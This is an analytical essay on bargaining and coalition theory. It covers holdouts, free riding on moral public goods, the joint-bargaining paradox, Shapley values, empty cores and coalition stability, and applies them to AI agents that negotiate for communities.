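Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran the two-stage game in a laboratory. The outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the model predicts, especially with more players. Letting people exchange non-binding messages beforehand helped little. The extra cooperation might come from a sense of fairness, and an agent that pursued only its principal's interests might not reproduce it.

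### Is honesty the best policy in a bargaining club?

Krier expects voluntary institutions to deal with holdouts. In his bargaining club, each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept to let a developer build. Software combines these prices into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, everyone gets the same clearing price. Krier claims that "being honest about your true minimum is the smartest move", because overstating it might make the deal fail and can't raise the payout.

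Whether he is right depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer is secretly willing to pay $120,000 in total. The lowest common price all three would accept is $30,000 each, or $90,000 in total. If the third homeowner pads their minimum to $35,000, the developer pays $105,000 and each homeowner gets $5,000 more.

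Padding might also make the deal fail, but the homeowner with the highest minimum would lose nothing if it did. An honest report gets them exactly their minimum, which leaves them no better off than having no deal, so a little padding can only help them. Members of a larger club may not know whose minimum is highest, but each still has a reason to pad a little, because their number affects the price only when it is the highest. The temptation would be even more obvious if the club instead added up the minimums and paid each member their own number.

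Members do best by reporting their minimums honestly if they can't influence the price. For example, the developer could name a price and the software could check whether everyone's minimum is below it. But then one high minimum can stop the project. If 100 homeowners each have a minimum that is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100,000, an offer of $90,000 each satisfies all of them with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent, although their average minimum is about $50,000.

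Krier's claim is much closer to the truth when the developer can do without some of the owners. If any 50 of 100 plots will do, an owner who inflates their price may lose the sale to a neighbour. AI agents could help a lot here by finding alternative sites quickly, but they can't create competition when the project needs one particular street.

For stubborn cases, Krier proposes an option fee. People who name very high prices would regularly pay a percentage of the price they name. At 1 percent a year, a $10 million claim would cost $100,000 a year. He also suggests that a coalition that vetoes a project should reimburse everyone else's losses. Both measures would discourage bluffing, but they would also charge people who really do value their street that highly. Both also require someone to collect money from people who never agreed to pay it, which makes the club less voluntary than Krier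 suggests.

The same difficulty affects his example of 10,000 residents who name a collective price for a factory's pollution. Their agents could form the coalition instantly, but they would still have to find out how much compensation each resident really needs, and every resident would have a reason to exaggerate.

### When a million people want the same thing a little

Free riding may matter most for moral public goods. Many people want these goods to exist for moral reasons, and all of them benefit once anyone provides the goods. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values a galaxy of their own simulations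 a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good.

If each person acts alone, they all choose simulations and each gets a value of 1. If they all switch, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000.

Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards. In general, if N people each value the shared good m times as much as the private one, pooling makes everyone better off when N × m is greater than 1. The running example has 100 people, so they would have to value the shared good more than a hundredth as much as the private one.

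Forethought concludes from this that power should be spread widely. A dictator who owned all million galaxies would fill them with simulations, because there would be nobody to pool with. In a second example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion and value spending on their simulations 5 billion times as much as spending on the shared good. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they can coordinate and nothing if they can't. A single owner of all the money would also spend nothing on it.

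But each of the million would most like the others to switch while they keep their own galaxy, which would give them 1,000.999 instead of 1,000. Forethought therefore warns against highly fragmented governance, including a world where everyone has complete control over their own resources. It favours broadly shared power and a government that can tax people to fund shared goods they vote for. It acknowledges that a minority would then pay for things it is indifferent to, while the goods it wants might go unfunded.

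The argument also depends on people's preferences. If people always spend the same fraction of their resources on shared goods, as many seem to today, neither coordination nor the distribution of power makes a difference. If people want only a fixed amount for themselves, concentrated power can produce more of the shared good, because only one dictator needs that amount instead of each of a million people.

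Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts could replace taxes. An assurance contract, for example, commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, nobody can free ride, but one refusal or one mistake about someone's preferences stops the deal. If only 90 percent must sign, people are tempted not to sign and to let the others pay.

Forethought models the 90 percent version with people who decide separately whether to sign. With 1,000 people who each value $1 of the shared good as much as one cent for themselves, the contract succeeds about 33 percent of the time. With 100 million people who value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract succeeds about 0.001 percent of the time, although each signer would pay $1 and get $900 worth of benefit. If those 100 million people value it at a tenth of a cent instead, the gains are a hundred times larger and the contract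 succeeds 99 percent of the time. So voluntary contracts can work in very large groups, but only if the gains are enormous.

Variations on the contract don't help much. Paying signers a small bonus if the contract fails makes signing slightly more attractive, but people still hope to get the good without paying for it. Quadratic funding, which matches people's donations, needs an outside source of money. Forethought says it has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed. Since agents could easily run thousands of rounds, such schemes may be the most promising to study.

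Agents whose values are completely transparent might make unanimous contracts less likely to fail, because an organiser could invite exactly the people who would accept. But Forethought points out that people could then change their own values to avoid paying. If someone truly stops caring about the shared good before the organiser arrives, the organiser leaves them out and the others pay. Everyone has the same incentive, so the good may never get funded. The organiser could promise in advance to invite everyone who had ever cared, but this might start a race to commit first.

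Forethought sees evidential cooperation in large worlds as one way to remove the temptation to free ride without force. A person might treat their own choice as evidence of what very many similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. If keeping their galaxy for themselves suggests that all those others will do the same, free riding no longer looks attractive. This works only if people accept a disputed theory of rational choice, so a bargaining system can't rely on it.

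### Does a group agent solve free riding?

Group agents would make the negotiation over the archive much easier. The archive should be worth about 30 systems to community A's 60 members and 20 to B's 40. Nobody knows how much any one member values it, but averages over many people are fairly predictable. A's total will usually be within four or five systems of 30, so its agent can't plausibly claim that its members hardly care. If both agents can bind their members, they can agree that A contributes 24 systems and B contributes 16. Agreement is harder if a whole community's enthusiasm is uncertain, because its agent can then gain by hiding how much its members care, but two agents with private information still do far better than a hundred.

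Neither community would build the archive alone at a cost of 40, so neither can free ride on the other. If it cost only 25, A would gain by building it alone, so B's agent could refuse to contribute. Free riding also returns when there are many communities. If the 100 people formed 20 communities of five, 16 of them could cover the cost, and the other four could hope to get the archive without contributing.

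The agent still has to collect the money inside each community. About 24 members of A value the archive at less than the 0.4 they would each pay, so they have a good reason to leave if members can do so after hearing the terms. Even a member who values the archive at 0.9 has a good reason to leave if they think the deal will go ahead without their 0.4.

It helps if people commit before they know how much they will care about each project. At that point, everyone expects to gain 0.1 from the archive. In Hellwig's model, too, people would accept an efficient scheme before learning their own values, but some would reject it afterwards. A community might therefore ask people to join for many years and many projects at once. But someone who never joins can expect to gain 0.5 from an archive that the others pay for, so early commitment doesn't remove the temptation to stay out.

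A group agent therefore ends free riding only if membership is compulsory or members would lose enough by leaving. Compulsory membership is equivalent to the levy of 0.4 and leaves the same 40 people worse off, and a government could collect that levy just as well from people with personal agents. A voluntary group would have to offer members something it can withhold from everyone else, such as help in their other negotiations, and members would have to value that help more than the 0.4 systems they could save by staying out.

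## Does bargaining as one bloc raise or lower a group's share?

A group agent could attract members by getting them better deals with outsiders. Unions and buying clubs are based on the idea that people get more by bargaining together, but bargaining theory supports this only in some situations. In others, people who merge into one bloc get less than they would have separately, and the outsiders get the difference.

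### Two people who count as one

Three people can share a prize of size 1 if they all agree, and they get nothing otherwise. The product of their three gains is largest when each receives 1/3. If two of them merge and send a single agent who counts as one party, there are only two gains to multiply, and the product is largest when each party receives 1/2. The two members of the bloc then get 1/4 each. Merging reduces each member's share by a quarter and increases the third person's share by half.

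John Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga repeat a common explanation that a group bargaining as one party exchanges several "rights to talk" for a single one, which benefits everyone outside the group.

A simple model shows why a right to talk is valuable. In each round, chance picks one party to propose a division, and all the others must accept it. A refusal leads to another round, but the delay shrinks the prize to a fraction δ of its size. A party that expects a share v will therefore accept δv now, and the proposer keeps whatever remains. If a party has probability p of being the proposer, its expected share is

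v = p × [1 − δ(1 − v)] + (1 − p) × δv,

which simplifies to v = p. Each party can expect a share equal to its chance of making the proposal. Three separate people each propose a third of the time. After the merger, the bloc proposes half the time, although its two members used to propose two thirds of the time between them.

Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, built a general solution for bargaining between groups. It treats a coalition as a player whose preferences combine those of its members. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, write it as a Nash product in which each person's gain has an exponent of one divided by the size of their group. For the three people above, the product is

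x₁^(1/2) × x₂^(1/2) × x₃,

which peaks at 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

This formula assumes that a single representative can replace a group of identical people without changing what each of them gets. Anyone who thinks that a group of a million should count for more than a group of ten will reject that assumption. But Bergantiños and colleagues show that five solutions from the literature on more general games also reduce to this formula when nothing can happen without everyone's consent.

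### When some of the votes are enough

The result changes if a deal can go ahead without everyone. Imagine five voters, any three of whom can take the prize. Each voter's Shapley value, the average of what they add over all orders of joining, measures how much they can expect. For a player i among n players, the formula is

Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, s is the number of people in S, and v(S) is what S can get by itself.

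In this vote, only the third voter to join adds anything, because two voters get nothing and three get the whole prize. Each voter joins third in one fifth of all possible orders, so each has a value of 1/5, and any two have 2/5 together.

If two voters merge, four players remain: a bloc with two votes and three people with one each. The bloc completes a majority if it arrives second or third, but not if it arrives first, when it has only two votes, or last, when the other three have already won. It is decisive in two of its four possible positions, so its value is 1/2, or 1/4 for each member. Each outsider's value falls from 1/5 to 1/6.

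| Votes needed, out of five | Two separate voters, combined | The same two as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 1/4 |

Merging helps unless the rule requires every vote. When two of five voters merge and any three votes are enough, the other three can do without the bloc only if they all agree, whereas they could easily replace one separate voter with another. When the rule requires all five votes, each separate voter already has a veto, so merging reduces the pair's two vetoes to one.

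The difference is large for a large community. If the 60 members of community A voted as a bloc, they would win every majority vote among the 100 people, so the bloc's Shapley value would be 1. If every party had to consent and A counted as one party among 41, its value would be 1/41.

Most real negotiations fall between these cases, because some smaller groups have useful alternatives and others don't. According to Ray and Vohra (2025), there is still no widely applicable account of how people would divide a surplus in that situation. The Shapley value is a reasonable measure of what each party can expect, but actual bargainers may not follow it.

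### Substitutes and complements

In Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky's analysis, *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (1988), two groups of workers do better in a joint union if the employer can easily replace one group with the other, but they can do better in separate unions if the employer needs both.

For example, a firm earns 120 with two workers and nothing with none, and the workers earn nothing without the firm. The table uses Shapley values and treats a joint union as one party, so the union always receives half of the 120.

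| Firm's earnings with one worker | Each worker's share, bargaining separately | Each worker's share in a joint union |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.3 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 40 | 30 |

In the first row, the workers are substitutes. Once the firm has hired one, the other adds only 20, so the firm can pay both little. A joint union stops the firm from using one worker against the other. In the last row, the workers are complements, and either can stop production alone. The firm and the two workers are then in the same position as the three people in Harsanyi's paradox, and merging reduces the workers' pay by a quarter.

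People who bargain over values can be substitutes or complements. If settlers need one refuelling station and any of ten wilderness lovers could provide the site, the ten owners are substitutes and would gain by selling through one agent. If the settlers' route has to cross all ten owners' systems, the owners are complements, and ten personal agents could demand more in total than one group agent that counts as a single party. But this assumes that they reach a deal, and when owners hide how much they would accept, ten vetoes make it more likely that the route is never built.

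Merging can help groups even when their negotiations are independent. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues consider cable television operators in two cities, where a deal in one city doesn't affect the value of a deal in the other. A 1992 American law allowed broadcasters to demand payment from operators who carried their signals, and people in the industry thought that an operator with systems in several cities had an advantage.

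Chae and Heidhues found two reasons why a merged operator might still do better. While it negotiates in one city, it can count on its income from the other, so a breakdown is less frightening. The two owners also share the loss if talks break down, and both effects can make them bolder. Merging doesn't take away a right to talk either, because each negotiation already had only one operator in it.

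For example, suppose an operator is cautious, with utility equal to the square root of its income, and the broadcasters care only about average income. The Nash product then gives an operator with one city a third of the gains there. If two operators merge, share everything equally and treat the other city's deal as settled when bargaining in each one, they get about 46 percent in each city. If the operators weren't cautious, they would get half with or without the merger. A group agent that deals with many other communities at once might help its members in the same way, provided they fear losses less when they have other income.

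### Keeping the members' weight

A bloc avoids the paradox if it keeps a weight of one for each member, because, as Kalai showed, weights can stand in for numbers of bargainers. In the opening example, the product becomes x² × (1 − x), where x is the bloc's share. It peaks at x = 2/3, so each of the three people gets 1/3 again.

*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) describes a procedure that produces such weights. The procedure first picks one member of each bloc at random to suggest a deal, which the rest of the bloc must approve. It then picks one bloc at random to put its deal to the others. A bloc's chance of being picked is proportional to its size, whereas in Vidal-Puga's earlier version every bloc had the same chance. This change lets people keep their right to talk when they join a bloc.

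He tests the two rules on a small economy with three traders. The first two can produce 2 as a pair, the third can produce about 2.69 alone, and all three together can produce about 5.19. Working together therefore gains the pair and the third trader an extra 0.5 to divide.

| | Share of the 0.5 that goes to the pair | Each member of the pair receives |
|---|---|---|
| They bargain separately | – | 1.135 |
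| They merge and count once | 1/2 | 1.125 |
| They merge and keep both rights to talk | 2/3 | 1.167 |

In a second version of the example, the pair have better information about each other and can produce 2.5 without the third trader. Cooperating with the third trader then adds nothing to what the two sides can produce alone. Each member of the pair receives 1.25 after merging under either rule, compared with about 1.22 when they bargain separately. The effect of a merger therefore depends on what the members can do without the outsider as well as on how they are counted under the rules.

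In the published version of the article, Vidal-Puga (2012) proves that the paradox disappears under the size-based rule in every convex game. A game is convex if a newcomer always adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller group inside it. The three-person prize is convex because the last person to agree adds the whole prize, but the majority vote is not, because a fourth voter adds nothing once three have joined.

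Weighting by headcount creates a different problem. Vidal-Puga considers two people who would split a prize equally. If one of them teams up with a third person who contributes nothing, the size-based rule cuts the other person's share from 1/2 to 1/3. He compares this to a negotiator who says he has to check with his wife, so the other side has to convince two people. A headcount rule would reward communities for recruiting members who don't care about the matter at hand. If A could sign up 20 newcomers with no interest in star systems, its weight would rise from 60 to 80, and its share against B's 40 would rise from 60 percent to about 67 percent.

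### An alliance without a common negotiator

Members of a coalition can also agree to share their winnings while still bargaining individually. In *On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai and Watanabe (2005) let people form coalitions before they negotiate over a dollar, and let each coalition redistribute what its members win. Everyone ends up in one coalition and receives exactly what they would have expected without any coalitions, so the paradox disappears but joining brings no advantage.

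Imai explains in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that this happens because a coalition in that model doesn't have to act as a single player. Its members keep their own chances to propose, and replacing them with a representative who counted as one player would only reduce those chances. Personal agents can therefore form an alliance and promise to support each other while each keeps its own place in the bargaining.

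Imai also found that such alliances can gain when people differ in how cautious they are. Player 1's utility is proportional to money, while players 2 and 3 have square-root utilities. The Nash solution gives player 1 half the dollar and the other two a quarter each. But if players 2 and 3 send one representative who is as cautious as they are and counts as one player, their combined share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

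The pair does better by changing how they split what they win. Let y be their total winnings, and let player 3 receive ky² of it, where k is a number they fix in advance. Player 3's utility is then the square root of ky², which is proportional to y, so player 3 bargains as toughly as player 1. Player 2 accepts any offer that player 3 accepts, so how much the outsider has to give up depends on player 3's attitude, and the pair's share rises to 2/3.

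The pair gains as a whole, but one member may not. Imai claims that both gain when k is 1/4, but by his formula player 3 would receive 1/4 × (2/3)² = 1/9, less than the 1/4 he could get alone, and player 2 would take the pair's remaining 5/9. When Imai lets any player propose any coalition, he finds that the proposer benefits but the partner may not.

The contract works much like an instruction to a tough negotiator, and a community could give its group agent a similar instruction. The community's opponents could do the same, though, and Imai doesn't claim to have found the best contract in general. He also notes that the scheme is unnatural in one way: members have little reason to object to strange terms for other totals, because only one total will ever occur.

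### The two communities and their 100 systems

In the running example, a deal needs everyone's consent, and the deal reached by 100 personal agents leaves 45 systems untouched. A single agent for community A might ask only for untouched systems, because 45 of A's 60 members want them. The outcome would then depend on how much weight A's agent has and whether B also bargains as a bloc.

| Who bargains | Product to maximise | Systems left untouched |
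|---|---|---|
| 100 personal agents | x^45 × (100 − x)^55 | 45 |
| A as one vote, B's 40 personal agents | x × (100 − x)^40 | 2.4 |
| A's 60 personal agents, B as one vote | x^45 × (100 − x)^16 | 73.8 |
| A and B as one vote each | x × (100 − x) | 50 |
| A and B weighted by headcount | x^60 × (100 − x)^40 | 60 |

If A alone merges and counts once, it loses almost everything, because one vote for wilderness faces 40 votes for settlement. In the third row, B does the same and its 40 votes become one. Only A's 15 dissenters prevent an even more one-sided result. Under a rule of one vote per party, neither community should be the first to appoint a group agent.

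If both communities have already merged, one vote each gives A 50 systems. That is fewer than A would get by headcount, while B, with only 40 members, gets more. Equal votes for communities always favour small ones and give communities a reason to split. If B divided into two communities of 20, the product would be x × (100 − x)², and only about 33 systems would stay untouched. A could then split as well, and if everyone kept splitting, each person would eventually have their own agent again.

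Weighting agents by headcount removes that temptation, since two communities of 20 count the same as one of 40. It also lets A's agent keep 60 systems untouched, 15 more than personal agents would have. The agent gets the additional 15 by using the weight of A's 15 dissenters for something they oppose, so not all of A's members benefit.

The mandate therefore matters as much as the weight. Chae and Heidhues's solution would count each of A's members separately, with an exponent of 1/60. Together, the 45 who want wilderness would have an exponent of 0.75, the 15 dissenters 0.25, and B's members 1. The product would be

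x^0.75 × (100 − x)^1.25,

which leaves 37.5 systems untouched. Under this mandate, the wilderness lovers do worse than they would with personal agents. They bargain as part of a group that counts once, and they also share its single vote with people who disagree with them.

A bloc might also change what happens if talks fail. For example, an organised community A might be able to protect 20 systems without a deal, while the other 80 go to waste. If each bloc has one vote, the product becomes (x − 20) × (100 − x), which is largest at x = 60, so 60 systems stay untouched instead of 50. Against B's 40 personal agents, A would get about 22 instead of 2.4. A community that can act together when talks fail may therefore gain from organising even if the rules undercount it.

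### Who has to approve the deal?

A group agent may negotiate a deal that its members still have to ratify. *Bargaining collectively* (Bond and Eraslan, 2005) shows that a stricter ratification rule can make the group easier to exploit, and not just a tougher bargainer, as people often assume because the other side has to satisfy more members. In the paper's model, an outsider makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer that treats all members equally. Each member has private information about what the offer is worth, and they vote without talking to each other first.

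In one example, a firm offers its creditors a share of its future cash flow in return for cancelling its debt. If they refuse, they close the firm and get $100 in total. The cash flow will be $100 or $200, with equal probability, but nobody knows which. A large group that votes by majority behaves as if it knew which, because the vote combines its members' scattered information. The firm therefore offers half of its cash flow. The creditors accept when the cash flow is $200 and refuse when it is $100, so they get $100 either way and gain nothing from the negotiation.

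If all the creditors must agree, they always reject an offer of half, so the firm has to offer more to have any chance of acceptance. Half would give them no more than closure would in the good case and only $50 in the bad case, and the vote no longer separates the two cases reliably. The creditors still make mistakes, but Bond and Eraslan prove that they do better on average than under majority rule.

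The result reverses when the cash flow is $150 or $200. Under majority rule, the firm could offer half, which would succeed only in the good case and leave it $50 on average. It instead offers two thirds, which the creditors always accept and which leaves it about $58 on average. Under a unanimity rule, the creditors would always accept an offer of less than two thirds, so they lose and the firm gains.

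Under unanimity, creditors accept too little because each one's yes matters only if everyone else has also said yes. In that case, the others have probably seen encouraging signs, so it makes sense for a creditor to ignore a discouraging sign of their own. But if everyone reasons this way, they say yes without good evidence, and a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it appears.

When members differ mainly in what they know, unanimity helps a large group if the outsider would otherwise make a low offer that succeeds only in good conditions. It hurts the group if the outsider would otherwise make a high offer that always succeeds. Every rule short of unanimity gives nearly the same result in a large group, so a two-thirds rule isn't a compromise between simple majority and unanimity. Bond and Eraslan's simulations suggest that ten members are often enough for these results to hold approximately.

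A group agent that collects all its members' information and decides for them would behave much like the majority in these examples. This would hurt the creditors of the first firm, which has to improve its offer only because they can't combine what they know. Personal agents that shared all their information before voting would plausibly have the same disadvantage. Bond and Eraslan leave out such communication, though they expect their results to hold if some information stays private.

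Members may also disagree because they want different things, as they do in community A. Unanimity then works much less well, because if some people might prefer no deal to even the best offer, the chance that everyone approves falls to zero as the group grows. Under some further conditions, Bond and Eraslan find that some majority rule would leave both the group and the outsider better off than unanimity would.

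## Do coalitions of personal agents hold together?

A bloc can bargain as one party only while its members stay in it. Krier expects personal agents to form blocs almost instantly. In his factory example, the 10,000 residents' agents take only "a nanosecond" to form a "digital union" that sets the price of extra pollution. But an agent can leave just as quickly if somebody offers its principal more.

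Whether anyone will make such an offer depends on how many residents must consent. Suppose there are three residents, and the extra emissions are worth 90 to the factory after it has compensated everyone for the harm. If the factory needs all three to consent, a union that asks for 60 is fairly safe, because the factory gains nothing by winning over one or two members. If it needs only two, it can offer two residents 25 each, more than the 20 each would get through the union. The third resident would rather consent for 10 than get nothing, and so undercuts one of the others. The price keeps falling until the factory keeps almost all of the 90.

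### Ninety units and three people

A division is in the core if no group of people could make all its members better off by leaving and acting alone. When the factory needs two of three consents, the only division in the core gives the factory everything, so a stable division exists even though the union is unstable.

Sometimes the core is empty, so every possible division gives some group a reason to leave. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe divide 90 by majority vote. Any two of them can take it all, so a stable division must give every pair at least 90:

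a + b ≥ 90, a + c ≥ 90, b + c ≥ 90.

Adding these up gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 270, so the three would need 135 in total, and they have only 90.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe start with 30 each, and any two of them can vote to change the split. Ana and Ben can vote for 45 each and leave Chloe with nothing. Chloe can then offer Ben 50 and keep 40, which leaves Ana with nothing. Ana can then offer Chloe 45 and keep 45, and Ben has to look for a new partner. People might give up after a few rounds because they are tired, but agents that exchange a thousand offers a second would only repeat the cycle faster.

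The same thing happens in larger groups. If any k of n people can decide how to divide a total V, a stable division requires

V × n/k,

which is more than V unless k = n. For 100 people who divide 90 by a majority of 51, that comes to about 176. Only a unanimity rule makes the core non-empty.

Majority voting doesn't always cause a cycle. If the 100 people in the running example vote only on how many star systems to leave untouched, the 55 settlers choose zero, and no majority prefers anything else. Cycles arise when a majority can also decide who owns the systems. Any 51 people can then take everything from the other 49, who need to win over only two of the 51 to reverse the decision.

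### The laundry and the two factories

In 1981, the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen used an example with an empty core to argue against the Coase theorem, according to which costless bargaining leads to the most valuable outcome whoever holds the legal rights. In their example, pollution from two factories harms a laundry. They concluded that the theorem "cannot be proved if the core of the game is empty" (quoted in Vind 1992, *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*).

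| Firms that cooperate | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| Small factory alone | $3,000 |
| Large factory alone | $8,000 |
| Laundry alone | $24,000 |
| Both factories | $15,000 |
| Small factory and laundry | $31,000 |
| Large factory and laundry | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The three firms earn the most together, $40,000, if the laundry pays both factories to close. But the amounts that each pair could earn on its own add up to $82,000. Since each firm belongs to two pairs, the three would need at least $41,000 to divide the money so that no pair could do better by leaving. If the law instead made the factories pay for the harm, they would close without negotiating, because their pollution costs the laundry $16,000 and they can earn at most $15,000 together. The legal rule therefore affects whether the firms reach the efficient outcome, even when bargaining is free.

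In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, a comment on the article of the same name, Coase accepted the article's arithmetic but not its conclusion. He started from an agreement that gives the small factory $4,750, the large factory $9,750 and the laundry $25,500. The large factory and the laundry can gain a combined $750 by leaving the agreement and joining with each other. The small factory then wins back the laundry, the two factories team up, and so on. Coase followed the cycle for six rounds, splitting each gain equally, and found that average profits settle at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three firms would have done better to keep their original agreement, so firms that look ahead have a reason not to start the cycle.

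Coase put more weight on the fact that real contracts bind people for a period and carry penalties. Each factory could promise that, if it reopened, it would pay the laundry $10,000 per period, and the laundry could promise $20,000 to any factory it left out of a two-party deal. No firm could then gain by leaving, and Coase saw no reason for any of them to object to these clauses if the alternative was endless renegotiation.

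### What it takes to keep members in

Penalties can be fairly small. Ana and Ben each gain 15 by abandoning the equal split, so a penalty of 15 each is enough to stop them. In general, when n people share V equally and any k can take it all, the penalty must be at least

V/k − V/n.

If 100 people share 90 units equally, each gets 0.9. Under a 51-vote rule, 51 of them could split the 90 among themselves and gain about 0.86 more each. Under a 90-vote rule, the smallest winning group would gain only 0.1 more each. A higher threshold therefore makes a coalition easier to hold together, but it also gives holdouts more power.

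Personal agents could set up such penalties easily. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which software holds money until the parties have kept their promises. Each of the three residents could deposit 10 and lose it by dealing with the factory separately. To make leaving worthwhile, the factory would then have to pay two defectors more than 30 each, or more than 60 in total, when it could get the whole union's consent for 60. A digital union that binds its members this way could last, but agents could no longer enter and leave it at will.

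Binding contracts don't determine which coalition forms. Ana and Ben could lock in 45 each before Chloe makes an offer, so each person would have a reason to sign with someone quickly. In the laundry example, a binding deal between the large factory and the laundry would leave $1,000 to gain by bringing in the small factory. All three could agree to amend the contract and reach the efficient outcome, but their shares would depend on who signed first.

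Bargaining rules can remove this race. In *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, Ju and Vidal-Puga put the players in a random order. Each new player either joins an existing coalition on its terms or proposes a new deal to everyone, which a coalition accepts only if all its members agree. Coalitions can merge, but members can't desert them. If the round ends without a deal among everyone, the players usually start again in a new order, but bargaining may stop, leaving each coalition with only what it can achieve alone. They prove that this game has an equilibrium in which the players reach an efficient agreement. When the players can transfer value freely, as with money, each expects to receive their Shapley value, which is 30 each for Ana, Ben and Chloe. But somebody has to prevent side deals outside the procedure.

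Krier has a simpler reason to expect stability. He says constant renegotiation is expensive "even for AGI", so agents would settle on stable arrangements to save computing power. This fits badly with his claim that agents will cut the cost of a negotiation to pennies. Ana gains 15 out of 90 by switching partners, so she would still switch if the computing cost her a few pennies.

Aivazian and Callen later argued that other bargaining costs can make the problem worse. Suppose a two-party deal in the laundry example costs $100 to arrange and a three-party deal costs $300, because it involves three pairs of firms. The three firms then have $39,700 to share, but a stable division needs $40,850, so the shortfall grows from $1,000 to $1,150. Although a cost of changing partners helps to keep a coalition together, a large coalition is harder to sustain if bargaining costs rise steeply with the number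 of members.

### Which threats should bargainers take seriously?

The Nash bargaining solution accounts for what each person gets if talks fail, but not for what several people could get by leaving together. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend it to account for the threat of a group leaving. Their solution still maximises the Nash product, but only among divisions that no coalition has a credible reason to reject. A coalition's threat changes the deal only if its members would otherwise get less than they could by leaving.

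Suppose Ana and Ben could leave with 72, while no other pair could get anything without the third person. An equal split of 90 gives each person 30, but Ana and Ben could have 36 each by leaving. They would leave only if both gained, so giving one of them 36 is enough to keep the group together. The other two people then receive 27 each.

If any two of the three could leave with 72, the core would be empty, because a stable division would need 108 and only 90 is available. Vohra and Ray's solution still gives two people 36 each and the third 18. If any two could take the whole 90, it would give two people 45 each and the third nothing. The cycle stops because Vohra and Ray assume that a breakaway pair with equal bargaining weights must divide its winnings equally, so Chloe can't offer Ben 50 to join her. In a real negotiation, her agent could make that offer unless all the agents were committed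 to the same rule of division.

Vohra and Ray also ask which coalitions form when a coalition's actions affect people outside it. In one example, three countries pay to reduce pollution, and all three benefit from every reduction. If the countries are identical, the payoffs are as follows.

| Arrangement | Each cooperating country | Each country on its own |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 3.46 | – |
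| Two cooperate | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| None cooperate | – | 2.67 |

A country that leaves the full agreement gains slightly, because the other two still do better together than apart and keep reducing pollution. Every country has this same incentive to leave, so the full agreement fails even though it produces the largest total. This is free riding again, but here countries can write binding contracts within a coalition.

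A cartel of three identical firms can hold together for the opposite reason. In convenient units, each firm earns 12 in the cartel and 9 if all three compete. A firm that left would earn 16 if the other two stayed together, but they would then earn only 8 each, so they would separate too. The firm that left would end up with 9 instead of 12, so it has no reason to leave. Coalitions of agents may therefore be more stable when one departure would cause everyone else to leave. Members could threaten to dissolve the coalition if anyone left, but the threat would not be credible if the remaining members would do better by staying together.

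In Vohra and Ray's model, people can only break away from the coalition they are in. They can't recruit outsiders when they leave, as people do in the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe. Vohra and Ray leave that case to future research.

### Three group agents have the same problem

Replacing thousands of bargainers with a few group agents does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the 15 dissenters leave community A and appoint their own group agent. The three group agents now have 45, 40 and 15 votes, so none has a majority but any two together do. If they divide 90 star systems by majority vote, they are in the same position as Ana, Ben and Chloe. A stable division would need 135 systems, and the agent with 15 votes is as useful a partner as the one with 45.

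A weaker partner may even be more attractive. In many real coalitions, members divide the prize after the coalition has formed, and a strong member can then demand a new split. *Too Big to Prevail* predicts that being too strong can hurt a player in this situation, and its experiment supports the prediction. The 40 settlers in B might therefore prefer to team up with the 15 dissenters, even if the wilderness lovers' agent promised them more, because they would expect an agent with 45 votes to reopen the deal.

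Reducing the number of parties to two removes the cycle, since neither has anyone else to join. If A keeps all its 60 members and every deal needs both communities' consent, B's only alternative to a deal with A is no deal. But this works only if A's members can't make separate deals. Otherwise, under majority voting, B's 40 members could form a majority by offering 11 of A's members ownership of some systems. So a group agent needs a binding commitment from its members, just as a coalition of personal agents does.

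### People in groups of three

Laboratory experiments suggest that an empty core affects how people bargain, though they don't keep switching to better offers forever. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, 2009) compared games with and without a core under different property rights. It found that inefficient agreements and cycling were more common when the core was empty, particularly if property rights were also poorly defined. In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025), three people negotiated freely over who would join a coalition and how to split the proceeds. They were much more likely to form a coalition of all three when a core existed.

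Tremewan and Vanberg tested a game very close to the division of 90. Three people bargained in real time over payments that arrived at regular intervals, but only while a majority agreed on the split. The most common agreement was an equal split between two people that left the third with nothing. Players switched agreements often, usually for an immediate gain. But the three-way equal split lasted longest once people reached it, and players were more willing to pass up a short-term gain if their coalition had already been stable.

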